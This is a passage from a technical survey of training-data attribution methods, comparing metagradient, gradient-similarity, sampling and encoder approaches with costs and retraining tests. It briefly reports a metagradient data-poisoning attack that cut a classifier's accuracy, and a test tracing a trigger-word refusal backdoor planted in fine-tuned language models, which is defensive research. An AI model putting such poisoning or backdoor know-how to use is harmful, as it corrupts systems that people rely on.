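| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 32 | 64 | 2 |

With 32 parts, the 8-billion-parameter model would need about 6 terabytes of storage for this run, compared with 98 terabytes to store every state. The backward pass requires additional computation because it still differentiates through a gradient at every step. Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to models with up to 2 billion parameters and to runs with thousands of steps.

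An older approach stores no states and runs the training steps in reverse to recover them. Engstrom and colleagues rejected it because of rounding errors and because even plain SGD is not reversible.

### Why training has to be smooth

An exact derivative is not always useful. The function $f(w) = w + 0.01\sin(1000w)$ has a slope of 11 at $w = 0$, but it rises by only about 1 between $w = 0$ and $w = 1$. The slope correctly describes a tiny ripple but is almost useless for predicting the larger trend.

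Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training recipes and found that the metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They call a recipe metasmooth if its metagradient changes slowly as the data change.

To measure this, they train three times: on the original data, after a small change to the data, and after twice that change. They check whether each parameter moves in the same direction both times, giving more weight to parameters that move further. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means every parameter kept moving in the same direction.

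For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, standard training recipes were not metasmooth. Widening the layers, scaling down the network's final output, and placing batch normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's values) before the nonlinear functions instead of after them made the recipes more metasmooth. The smoothest recipes were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones.

Metagradients can be powerful when the training recipe is smooth. Engstrom and colleagues used them to alter a small fraction of a classifier's training data to lower its overall accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%.

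### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses REPLAY for attribution. It computes the metagradient of a query once, then predicts the effect of removing any group of training examples by adding up their entries and reversing the sign.

MAGIC predicts how one particular training run would have turned out on different data if the starting parameters, the order of the data and all other random choices stayed the same. To predict the average outcome over many random seeds, one would have to repeat the calculation for several seeds and average the results.

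Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method on three models:

- a ResNet-9 trained from scratch on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 50 test images as queries
- GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia, with 50 test passages as queries
- Gemma-2B, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA on about 300,000 instruction examples, with 32 exam questions as queries

In tests that removed a random 1% of the training data and retrained the model, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96 for ResNet-9, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B it scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly. TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions had the wrong scale, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them before plotting them alongside MAGIC's.

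The scores fell as the removed share grew from 1% to 20%. This drop comes from the straight-line error in the three-number example. The slope is already exact, so a better derivative can't reduce the error.

These scores are much higher than any in the earlier retraining tests, but the task was also different. TRAK and EK-FAC are designed to predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, while this test measured predictions of how one specific run would change. The results show that the first-order formula can work for a neural network if the derivative is exact and the training is smooth. They don't show how much of the gap would remain if every method had to predict an average over seeds.

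MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation per query as training the model. One CIFAR-10 query took 15 minutes on an A100 GPU. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer, but most of their work is preparation that can be reused for every later query. MAGIC has to repeat its full computation for each query, so a hundred queries would take as much computation as 300 to 500 training runs.

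For a large pretrained model, even one query takes too much computation. On the 8-billion-parameter model that Chang and colleagues studied, one query would take six to ten times as much computation as building their whole gradient store, which can be reused for any number of queries.

Some applications need only one query. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses MAGIC to decide which demonstrations people should record next for a robot. The query is the total loss on a small set of demonstrations from the robot's target environment, so one metagradient scores every recording in the training data.

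### Sharing replays among many queries

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of replays when there are many queries. The backward pass is linear in the vector it starts from, so starting from a weighted combination of query gradients returns the same weighted combination of their metagradients. With 500 queries and only 50 replays, they can measure 50 such combinations instead of 50 individual queries.

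They still have to estimate each query's own metagradient from these combinations. Suppose there are two queries and two training examples, and the true metagradients are (3, 1) and (1, 1). One replay of the sum returns $u = (4, 2)$. The best estimate of each metagradient that uses only this direction is its projection onto $u$:

$$\frac{(3,1)\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u = (2.8,\ 1.4), \qquad \frac{(1,1)\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u = (1.2,\ 0.6)$$

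The first estimate is fairly good. The second estimate is worse because it makes the first training example look twice as important as the second example, when they matter equally.

Chen and colleagues compute the projection without knowing the metagradients. They run the recursion forwards once, with the training examples weighted by the entries of $u$. This produces a single vector of parameter changes, and its dot product with each query's gradient gives the missing numerator, so one forward pass is enough for all the queries. The paper's abstract describes the method as adding no overhead to existing metagradient software, but every replay needs this additional pass.

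The choice of combinations depends on the goal. MAGE, the first of the two algorithms, is designed to minimize the total squared error across the full table of influence scores, so it measures the combinations in which the query gradients are largest. But metagradient sizes vary widely between queries. Among 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, they varied by a factor of several hundred million, and the largest quarter accounted for over 99% of the sum of their squares. MAGE therefore reproduces the scores for those queries almost perfectly but captures little about the queries with the smallest metagradients.

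Chen and colleagues designed a second algorithm, SPELL, to maximise the linear datamodeling score, which counts every query equally. SPELL therefore estimates the size of each metagradient from the replays so far and scales the queries to be roughly equal before choosing the next combination.

They tested both on a ResNet-9 with 10 million parameters and on a 92-million-parameter language model similar to GPT-2, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories. The table gives linear datamodeling scores for 500 queries, based on 300 models, each retrained without a random 1% of the data. "Individual queries" means replaying some queries one by one and estimating the rest from them.

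| Replays | Choice of replays | ResNet-9 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Individual queries | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 50 | Random combinations | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 50 | MAGE | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 50 | SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | Individual queries | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 100 | Random combinations | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 100 | MAGE | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 | Every query (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 1.00 |

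With a tenth of the replays, SPELL reached almost 40% of MAGIC's score, and with a fifth it reached 50% to 55%. MAGE did no better than random combinations on this score, but it had the lowest squared error of the practical methods. With a fixed number of replays, SPELL and MAGE both became less accurate as the number of queries grew.

The size of a query's gradient predicts the size of its metagradient, with a rank correlation above 0.99 on both models. Users can therefore estimate how much their queries' metagradients vary in size before running any replays. If only the few queries with the largest metagradients matter, MAGE is the better choice. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries and 500 replays, MAGE scored 0.92 on the quarter of queries with the largest metagradients, and SPELL scored 0.76. On the quarter with the smallest, MAGE scored 0.35 and SPELL scored 0.59.

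Chen and colleagues did not compare their algorithms with EK-FAC or TRAK. SPELL's 0.34 with 50 replays is higher than the 0.25 that Ilyas and Engstrom reported for existing methods in a similar test on ResNet-9, though the training recipes differed. But each replay takes as much computation as three to five training runs, so 50 replays take as much as 150 to 250 runs, plus the forward passes. That is not far from the 300 models that the researchers retrained to check the scores. Sharing replays reduces the computation needed for exact unrolling on large sets of queries, but exact unrolling is still practical only for models that are quick to train.

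### What a finished model doesn't supply

An influence function needs only the final parameters and the training data. The unrolled methods need information about the training run as well.

| Method | What it needs from the training run |
|---|---|
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, the learning rates, the number of steps and the way the optimiser rescales gradients |
| REPLAY, MAGIC, MAGE and SPELL | A starting state with the optimiser's running averages, the exact batches in order, every other random choice, and code that repeats the run exactly |

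SOURCE doesn't need the order of the data because it averages over the possible orders. It does need other details of training, so someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use it. Bae and colleagues recommend influence functions or TRAK when those details are unavailable.

Even complete records may not be enough for the exact methods. If the original recipe wasn't smooth, its metagradient may be useless, and changing the recipe produces a different model from the one in question. Ilyas and Engstrom work around this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The later steps are then smooth enough, but the metagradient leaves out the effect of the data in those first steps. For Adam, they also add a small constant inside the square root by which it divides each gradient, because the metagradient can otherwise become extremely large.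 Developers who want exact metagradients have to plan for them before training starts.

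## Methods that avoid second derivatives

Without the inverse Hessian, the influence score reduces to $q^\top g_z$, the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient. Computing this plain gradient similarity doesn't require solving a linear system, fitting the curvature or keeping records of training. It measures how much one more small training step on the example would change the model's result on the query, and it treats steep and flat directions of the loss alike. Other methods try to recover some of the missing information from saved checkpoints, randomly perturbed models or the results of real training runs.

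### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measures an example's influence by how the query's loss changes during training. An ideal version of the score for example $z$ adds up the reductions in that loss from every step that used $z$. If each step uses a single example, the scores of all the examples add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss.

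Computing this would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical method, TracIn, approximates each reduction with a dot product and uses $k$ saved checkpoints in place of all the steps:

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\; q_i^\top g_{z,i}$$

Both gradients come from checkpoint $i$, and $\eta_i$ is the step size at that point. A positive score marks a helpful example.

The dot product approximates the change in loss from a single step well. On MNIST, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.978. The choice of checkpoints matters more. Gradients are tiny once training has converged, so Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling steadily.

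TracIn counts the immediate effect of each training step and ignores how later steps change that effect. In exact unrolling, every later step multiplies the parameter change from an earlier step by $I - \eta H_t$. The table uses the earlier example with curvatures 10 and 0.1, a step size of 0.1 and constant gradients, and treats every step as a checkpoint.

| Training steps | TracIn, A | TracIn, B | Unrolling, A | Unrolling, B |
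|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.296 | 0.300 |
| 1,000 | 210 | 300 | 1.200 | 0.300 |

B pushes only along the steep direction, where each training step erases the previous push. TracIn still counts all 1,000 pushes, so it ranks B first, even though A affects the final model four times as much.

Pruthi and colleagues argue that TracIn measures something different from leave-one-out retraining, and something better when the data contain near-copies. Suppose a model with one parameter starts at 0 and trains on ten copies of the value 1, one at a time, with a step size of 0.5. The query loss is half the squared difference between the parameter and 1, so it starts at 0.5. The first copy lowers it by 0.375, the second by 0.094, and all ten together by almost exactly 0.5. But removing any one copy and retraining would barely change the final loss, because the other nine still bring the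 parameter close to 1, so every copy would get a leave-one-out score near zero.

TracIn's ideal score depends on which copy of a training example came first, but its checkpoint formula gives every copy the same score. TracIn is therefore better suited to finding which data taught the model something than to predicting the result of a deletion, since deleting one high-scoring copy may have no effect.

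Pruthi and colleagues tested the method by giving 10% of CIFAR-10's training images wrong labels and ranking all the images by self-influence. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer. However, finding mislabelled images is a poor test of whether curvature matters, as the earlier results for random projection showed.

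TracIn computes a gradient for every training example at each of $k$ checkpoints, which multiplies the largest remaining computation by $k$. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) groups TracIn with LESS, a method that compares the gradients of LoRA weights and is popular for choosing fine-tuning data.

### Data Shapley in one training run

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a group's total payoff among its members. Each member receives its average contribution over all the smaller groups it could join. For training data, computing it directly requires retraining the model on a huge number of subsets.

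*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) treats each training step as a separate game. The players are the examples in the batch, and the payoff for any subset of them is the change in the query's loss that the step would produce using only that subset. An example's In-Run Data Shapley score is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps.

The first-order version has no Hessian term. Its value for one step is $-\eta_t\, q_t^\top g_{z,t}$, which is TracIn's score with the opposite sign. The second-order version adds

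$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\; g_{z,t}^\top H_t^{(q)} \sum_{j \in \text{batch}} g_{j,t}$$

where $H_t^{(q)}$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. The calculation multiplies by this matrix but never inverts it.

The extra term divides credit among similar examples. Suppose the one-parameter model is again at 0, the step size is 0.5, and a batch consists of two copies of the value 1. The paper's update adds their gradients, so the parameter moves to 1 and the query's loss falls by 0.5. The first-order version credits each copy with 0.5, for a total of 1, which is twice the actual fall. The second-order version credits each with 0.25, and would credit a copy alone in its batch with 0.375.

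Neither version needs to form the individual gradients. If each example gives a linear layer a single input vector, the dot product of two gradients is $(a^\top a')(\delta^\top \delta')$, where $a$ and $\delta$ are again the activations and back-propagated gradients. For the GPT-2 layer in the earlier examples, this takes 3,841 multiplications instead of 2.4 million. The software adds the query to each training batch, and the usual backward pass supplies everything needed to compute the scores. Training GPT-2 took almost no longer with first-order scores and about twice as long with second-order ones.

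The main restriction is that the queries must be known before training starts. The efficient calculation also assumes plain SGD, so it only approximates a run that uses Adam. The score leaves out how removing an example would have changed later steps, because each game starts from the parameters that the real run reached.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues used the scores to clean a 10-billion-token sample of the Pile, a large text dataset. The second-order version marked about 16% of the texts as harmful. After they removed these texts, GPT-2 reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer training steps. Removing the texts that influence functions marked as harmful also helped, but slightly less.

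*Traceprop* (2026) removes the need to know the queries in advance. It compresses and stores the per-example gradients that training computes anyway, so later queries need no extra pass over the data. Unlike first-order In-Run Data Shapley, it includes a curvature correction built from the same compressed gradients.

### The Bayesian influence function

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse Hessian with random movement around the trained model. Their method samples many nearby sets of parameters, favouring those with a low training loss, and records every example's loss at each one. If the losses on a training example and the query tend to rise and fall together, the example gets a high score:

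$$\mathcal{I}(z) = \text{Cov}\big(L(z, \theta),\, f(\theta)\big)$$

The paper uses the upweighting convention and puts a minus sign in front.

A covariance can replace an inverse because the parameters vary more in flat directions. Around the minimum of a quadratic loss, the variance in each direction is one divided by the total curvature. With total curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the variances are 0.1 and 10. The covariance with the query is then $0.1 \times 2 + 10 \times 0.1 = 1.2$ for example A, whose gradient is (2, 0.1), and $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ for example B. These are the exact influence scores. When the loss isn't exactly quadratic, the covariance also includes effects of higher derivatives, which the influence function omits.

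Each sampling step has three parts: a gradient step on a small batch, a pull of strength $\gamma$ back towards the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, and random noise:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[N\, \nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta_t) + \gamma(\theta_t - \hat\theta)\Big] + \text{noise of variance } \epsilon$$

Here $N$ is a setting that acts as the number of training examples, and $L_{\text{batch}}$ is the average loss on the batch. The pull serves as damping, with strength $\gamma/N$ relative to the average loss.

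After each sampling step, the software runs a forward pass on every query and every training example to be scored. It never needs their individual gradients, and it works with any differentiable architecture. But with 2,000 samples, each training example needs 2,000 forward passes, which take about as much computation as 700 gradients. Queries known in advance can all share the same samples. A later query needs forward passes at the same sampled parameters, so the sampler has to run again unless those parameters were saved.

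The method is therefore best for small sets of candidates. Kreer and colleagues scored 400 training sequences for 18 queries on the Pythia family of language models. For the largest models, this was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, which first had to fit its curvature factors on a million texts. EK-FAC would be faster for scoring millions of sequences. The method also gives the influence of every training token on every query token without extra computation, and it linked words such as "She" and the French "elle".

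In retraining tests with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian scores matched EK-FAC's to within the margin of error and beat plain gradient similarity, but took about five times as long to compute. The paper's version of the linear datamodeling score compares queries within each retrained model, rather than retrained models for each query, so its values aren't comparable with those in other papers.

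For Pythia-14M, a small language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the Bayesian method's best score after a wide search over settings was 0.11, compared with 0.20 for gradient similarity and 0.22 for EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling for language models and expect better samplers to close the gap. Part of the problem may be their settings of $\gamma = 50{,}000$ and $N = 800$, which are equivalent to a damping of about 62 and probably outweigh the curvature in most directions. Sampling noise could also hide the small influence that most training examples have on a query. Even with 1,200 independent samples, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses would typically be off by about 0.03, and successive samples aren't independent.

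*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) applies the same method to successive checkpoints to track how influence changes during training. For language models, it uses correlations, which are more stable than covariances.

### Daunce

Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, also measure how losses vary together, but across separately fine-tuned models. For each of $K$ models, they draw a random subset of the training data and a random number $\xi_i$ between 0 and 1 for each example. Starting from the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, they minimise

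$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[L(z_i, \theta) - 2\xi_i\, g_i^\top(\theta - \hat\theta)\Big]$$

with $n$ now the size of the subset. At $\hat\theta$, the gradient of this objective is the average of $(1 - 2\xi_i)\,g_i$, so each example pushes the model towards it or away from it with a random strength. The parameters settle at a distance of about $H^{-1}$ times the combined push. The covariance of two examples' losses across the $K$ models then estimates their influence on each other, up to a constant factor.

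This derivation assumes that the average of $g_i g_i^\top$ equals the Hessian, which holds when the model's predicted probabilities match the data. Otherwise, the method measures something slightly different. The derivation also assumes that fine-tuning reaches the new minimum.

On CIFAR-10 with 200 perturbed models, Daunce's linear datamodeling score was similar to EK-FAC's and higher than those of LoGra and single-model TRAK. The test compared Daunce's predictions with the outputs of 2,000 models retrained on random halves of the data.

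Pan and colleagues then scored 20,000 fine-tuning examples for each of two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each, they used LoRA to train 100 perturbed models for only 30 steps apiece. For maths, removing Daunce's top examples hurt the retrained model more than removing LoGra's. For instruction following, LoGra did slightly better when they removed 5,000 examples, and Daunce did better when they removed more.

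The 100 short training runs process 192,000 examples in total, while measuring all the losses takes 2 million forward passes, so scoring takes most of the computation, as with the Bayesian method. With 100 models, the random error in each correlation is about 0.1. This should matter less for totals over many queries, as in these removal tests, than for tracing one prediction.

A simplified version needs only a fine-tuning service and the resulting probabilities. Pan and colleagues used it on OpenAI models they had fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 500 of which trained the models to refuse whenever a trigger word appeared. For queries that set off the refusal, the top-ranked examples consistently included some containing the trigger word. This shows that attribution is possible without access to a model's parameters, but the test covered only a few queries with an unusually clear cause.

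### Training on the query instead

Since the influence formula is symmetric, we can also adjust the model on the query and see which training examples' losses change. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) make two copies of the model. They train one for ten steps to lower the query's loss and the other for ten steps to raise it. A training example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

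For small steps in a direction $s$, this difference is proportional to $s^\top g_z$. If the steps follow the query's plain gradient, the method reproduces gradient similarity using two forward passes in place of a training gradient. Berdoz and colleagues instead divide each entry of the query's gradient by the average squared gradient for that parameter. This rough curvature correction uses only first derivatives, ignores all interactions between parameters, and takes one pass over the training data to set up.

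Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the score can't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones. Each query also needs its own two forward passes over the whole training set. This is less work than computing the training gradients when there is only one query, but a store of compressed gradients is far better for hundreds of queries.

Berdoz and colleagues tested small GPT-2-style models trained on Wikipedia abstracts and on novels, mostly with the tail-patch test. On Wikipedia, one training step on the method's top ten passages changed the probability of the query text by 78%, compared with 57% for a keyword search and 9% for TrackStar. This test closely mirrors the method, so a good result is unsurprising. Retraining without the method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages gives better evidence. It raised the query's loss more than retraining without the passages chosen by the alternatives,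 but this check used only four queries.

### AirRep and Influcoder

A small text encoder can learn to predict influence, so that scoring an example takes one pass through the encoder and no gradients. Reliable training targets for the encoder are hard to find.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, train an encoder called AirRep on the results of real training runs. They fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter language model 10,000 times, each time on 1,000 examples, and measured its losses on other texts. AirRep, which has 30 million parameters, learns to predict which training subset gives the lower loss. When it scores a group of examples, it gives more weight to those most closely related to the query.

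The table gives linear datamodeling scores averaged over four fine-tuning datasets that were not part of AirRep's training data.

| Method | Numbers stored per example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same encoder before training | 384 | 0.08 |
| TracIn | 18,432 | 0.11 |
| LESS | 8,196 | 0.16 |
| LoGra | 18,432 | 0.18 |
| AirRep without group weighting | 384 | 0.20 |
| AirRep | 384 | 0.26 |

Once trained, AirRep was about 80 times faster than LoGra. Much of its lead in accuracy comes from the group weighting, which helps predict the effect of a whole subset but doesn't apply to an example scored alone. The lead ranged from 0.151 against 0.149 on one dataset to 0.46 against 0.27 on another.

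The 10,000 training runs require a lot of computation up front. A version with less training data, about as accurate as a smaller LoGra store, saved enough computation to make up for its set-up after 475,000 examples. AirRep takes only text as input, so a trained encoder gives the same scores for every model. Sun and colleagues found that it still worked well for models with up to 7 billion parameters, but they tested it only on fine-tuning.

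*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) uses a target that takes much less compute. It trains an encoder to reproduce the similarity between LoRA gradients in one particular model, with no curvature correction. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the encoder processed examples 35 times faster than LoGra on the model itself, and 18 times faster than the quickest comparable proxy, LoGra on a related 1.7-billion-parameter model. After training on only 300 samples, the encoder reproduced the target model's rankings better than any of the smaller proxy models did. Counting set-up time, it became faster overall than LoGra on the proxy after 25,000 examples.

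In a search for 66 toxic examples among 10,000, Influcoder's average precision was 0.65, compared with 0.63 for plain gradient similarity, 0.66 for LESS and 0.54 for an untrained encoder. Influcoder took about six minutes, including set-up, while LESS took 80 minutes. Kachler and colleagues warn that accuracy drops significantly on data unlike the encoder's training set. The encoder also inherits the errors of gradient similarity, which usually does worse than curvature-corrected scores in retraining tests.

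### What each method needs

The last column shows each method applied to the 2.4 million sentences and five queries in Dai and colleagues' grammar study. It excludes set-up and assumes three checkpoints for TracIn, 2,000 samples for the Bayesian method and 100 models for Daunce.

| Method | Training records or set-up | Per training example | Per query | Grammar study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Final model | One gradient | One gradient | 2.4 million gradients |
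| TracIn | Checkpoints and step sizes | One gradient per checkpoint | One gradient per checkpoint | 7.3 million gradients |
| In-Run Data Shapley, first order | Queries chosen before training | Almost nothing extra | A place in every batch | Little beyond training |
| In-Run Data Shapley, second order | Queries chosen before training | An extra backward pass at each use | A place in every batch | About one more training run |
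| Bayesian influence function | Final model and a sampling run | One forward pass per sample | One forward pass per sample | 4.9 billion forward passes |
| Daunce | 100 to 200 perturbed models | One forward pass per model | One forward pass per model | 244 million forward passes |
| Bidirectional optimisation | Average squared gradients | Two forward passes for every query | 20 training steps | 24 million forward passes |
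| AirRep | 10,000 small fine-tuning runs | One encoder pass | One encoder pass | 2.4 million encoder passes |
| Influcoder | Gradients for a few hundred or more examples | One encoder pass | One encoder pass | 2.4 million encoder passes |

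## How well the affordable estimates match reality

An influence score is a prediction about retraining, so it can be checked directly by retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared the predicted and actual changes in test loss from removing single training examples. The correlation was 0.999 for logistic regression but 0.03 for a small neural network.

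### Five sources of disagreement

To find out why, they changed the retraining procedure one step at a time until it matched what the influence calculation assumes. This splits the disagreement into five parts:

1. The **warm-start gap** arises because leave-one-out retraining starts from the original untrained parameters, while an influence function describes a shift from the trained ones.
2. The **proximity gap** comes from damping, which penalises moving away from the trained parameters.
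3. The **non-convergence gap** appears when training stopped early. Retraining without an example then also trains the model for longer on everything else.
4. The **linearisation error** comes from replacing a curve with a straight line.
5. The **solver error** comes from solving the linear system only approximately.

A model with two parameters shows how large the first gap can be. One training example requires $a = 1$ and another requires $b = 1$, and training starts from zero and reaches (1, 1). Without the second example, nothing moves $b$, so it stays at 0 if we retrain from zero and at 1 if we continue from (1, 1). The influence function matches the second result, predicting no change, because the example's gradient at (1, 1) is zero. Even an exact derivative through the whole training run would be zero, because training brings $b$ to 1 for any positive weight on the example.

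The table shows some of the measurements from the appendix to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* Each number is the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. The scale of the outputs differs between tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
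|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

In every neural network, the first three gaps are far larger than the linearisation and solver errors. Even for the transformer, where these two errors matter most, they make up only about 5% of the total. But the linearisation error rises sharply when more of the data is removed, as it did in the earlier group calculations.

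### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately approximate something other than leave-one-out retraining. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the fine-tuning target that Grosse and colleagues later used to test EK-FAC. In words, it is the model we get by starting from the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ and raising the loss on one example, while keeping the predictions on the training data and the parameters close to what they were:

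$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta, \hat\theta) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2$$

The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ has moved. With $\ell_i$ for the loss as a function of the model's outputs $y$, and $\hat y$ for the trained model's outputs, it is

$$D_i = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(\hat y) - \nabla \ell_i(\hat y)^\top (y - \hat y)$$

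For half squared error, this quantity is half the squared change in the prediction. For cross-entropy, minimising this quantity is equivalent to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels. In both cases, the trained parameters are already optimal before we change the weight of example $z$, even if training stopped early.

Suppose training on the values 1, 2 and 6 stops at $\theta = 2$ instead of reaching 3. If we continue without the 6, $\theta$ falls to 1.5, so the 6 seems to make a difference of only 0.5. But continuing with all three values would have raised $\theta$ to 3, so the actual difference is 1.5. The PBRF leaves out the effect of extra training. Without damping, it minimises $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 2)^2 - \frac{1}{6}(\theta - 6)^2$, which gives $\theta = 0$, a shift of $-2$. The influence function is a linear approximation to the PBRF and gives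 a shift of $-1.33$. If training had reached 3, the PBRF would give $\theta = 1.5$, the same as retraining without the 6.

On MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three targets for five networks. The correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, from −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from the original starting point, and from −0.28 to 0.51 with continued training. The researchers removed only 20 examples per network, so the low correlations are imprecise, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

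Another test compared two runs of continued training, one with the example and one without. Across four datasets, this raised the correlation with influence estimates from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from counting the effect of extra training as an effect of removing the example.

The PBRF formulates influence functions without unrealistic assumptions, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says, but this doesn't make the scores better predictions of retraining. Bae and colleagues could still use it to find over 80% of the mislabelled images in a dataset by checking the 20% of images it ranked highest. But someone who wants to know how a model would behave if a publisher had withheld its books needs to know what retraining would produce.

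### The fragility dispute

The PBRF was a response to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, in which Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with retraining. According to Bae and colleagues, Basu's team found that accuracy depended heavily on a network's width and depth, the penalty on large weights, the solver and the choice of test point, and called the estimates "erroneous". Bae and colleagues agree that a stronger penalty brings the estimates closer to retraining, but they found no strong relationship between accuracy and depth.

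Another reply, which Wang and colleagues argued, is that influence functions look worse than they are when the linear system is solved badly. ASTRA's higher datamodeling scores support this. The small solver errors in the table don't rule it out, because Bae and colleagues ran LiSSA for thousands of iterations with a tuned step size, whereas some published comparisons used ten. Their measure may also miss part of the error. Flat directions are roughly those that barely change the outputs on the training data, so a solver can get them wrong without changing those outputs much, even though a query may depend on them.

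Koh and Liang reported that the LiSSA solver was more accurate than conjugate gradients, but Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used different amounts of damping for the two solvers.

Schioppa and colleagues point out that two training runs can drift apart even when they start from the same parameters, see the data in the same order, and differ only in one example's weight. No solver can fix this. In unrolling, each step multiplies an earlier difference by $I - \eta H_t$. With a step size of 0.01, a difference along a direction whose curvature stays at −1 grows by a factor of 1.01 per step, which compounds to 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000. In their ResNet experiments, the most negative curvature was about −5.

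"Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do" concludes that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited amount of fine-tuning but not of retraining in general. This is still useful, since taking a few training steps on influential examples corrected a model's mistakes on language and image tasks. MAGIC's high scores show that the drift between original and retrained models isn't inevitable when the training recipe is smooth, but most recipes weren't designed to be smooth.

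### Retraining is a noisy target

Suppose removing one example raises the query's loss by 0.001 on average, and the loss varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. To measure the effect with a standard error half as large as the effect, we would need 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. If we remove 100 such examples together and their effects add up to 0.1, two runs with them and two without give the same relative precision.

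Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the definition of the problem should include the randomness of training. Training on a dataset produces one draw from a distribution of possible models, and the task is to predict how that distribution changes when an example is removed. Removing an example can change the distribution's spread as well as its average. In a small regression problem, removing one point changed the average prediction the most, while removing its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain.

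On this view, the near-zero correlations with leave-one-out retraining come mainly from noise, as in the earlier experiment on the concrete dataset. Mlodozeniec and colleagues made their predictions in that experiment by unrolling, but they also prove that unrolling converges to the influence function, apart from a component in completely flat directions. The proof allows a non-convex loss, but it assumes that training uses shrinking step sizes and settles at a local minimum where the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions. In a regression test, the correlation between the two methods reached about 0.9 late in training.

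Even with a fixed random seed, removing one example can shift every later example to a different position in the batches, which may produce a very different model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that appeared to harm an image transformer. Accuracy improved more when they chose the images from the average scores of ten models than when they chose them separately for each seed.

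The linear datamodeling score already measures a distributional quantity, the average output for each subset of the data. But if researchers train only one model per subset, noise prevents even a perfect prediction of the average from ranking the outputs perfectly. Training more models per subset raises the highest achievable score, but Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 test already needed 1,000 fine-tuned models, and a similar test on a large pretrained model would take too much compute to be feasible.

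### Which errors more computation removes

Errors in calculating the influence function shrink with more computation. Errors in what the function represents do not.

| Source of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Solver stopped too early | More iterations |
| Curvature approximated layer by layer | Iterating with the full Gauss-Newton matrix, as ASTRA does |
| Compressed gradients | A larger store |
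| Differences between training runs | Averaging scores over several trained models |
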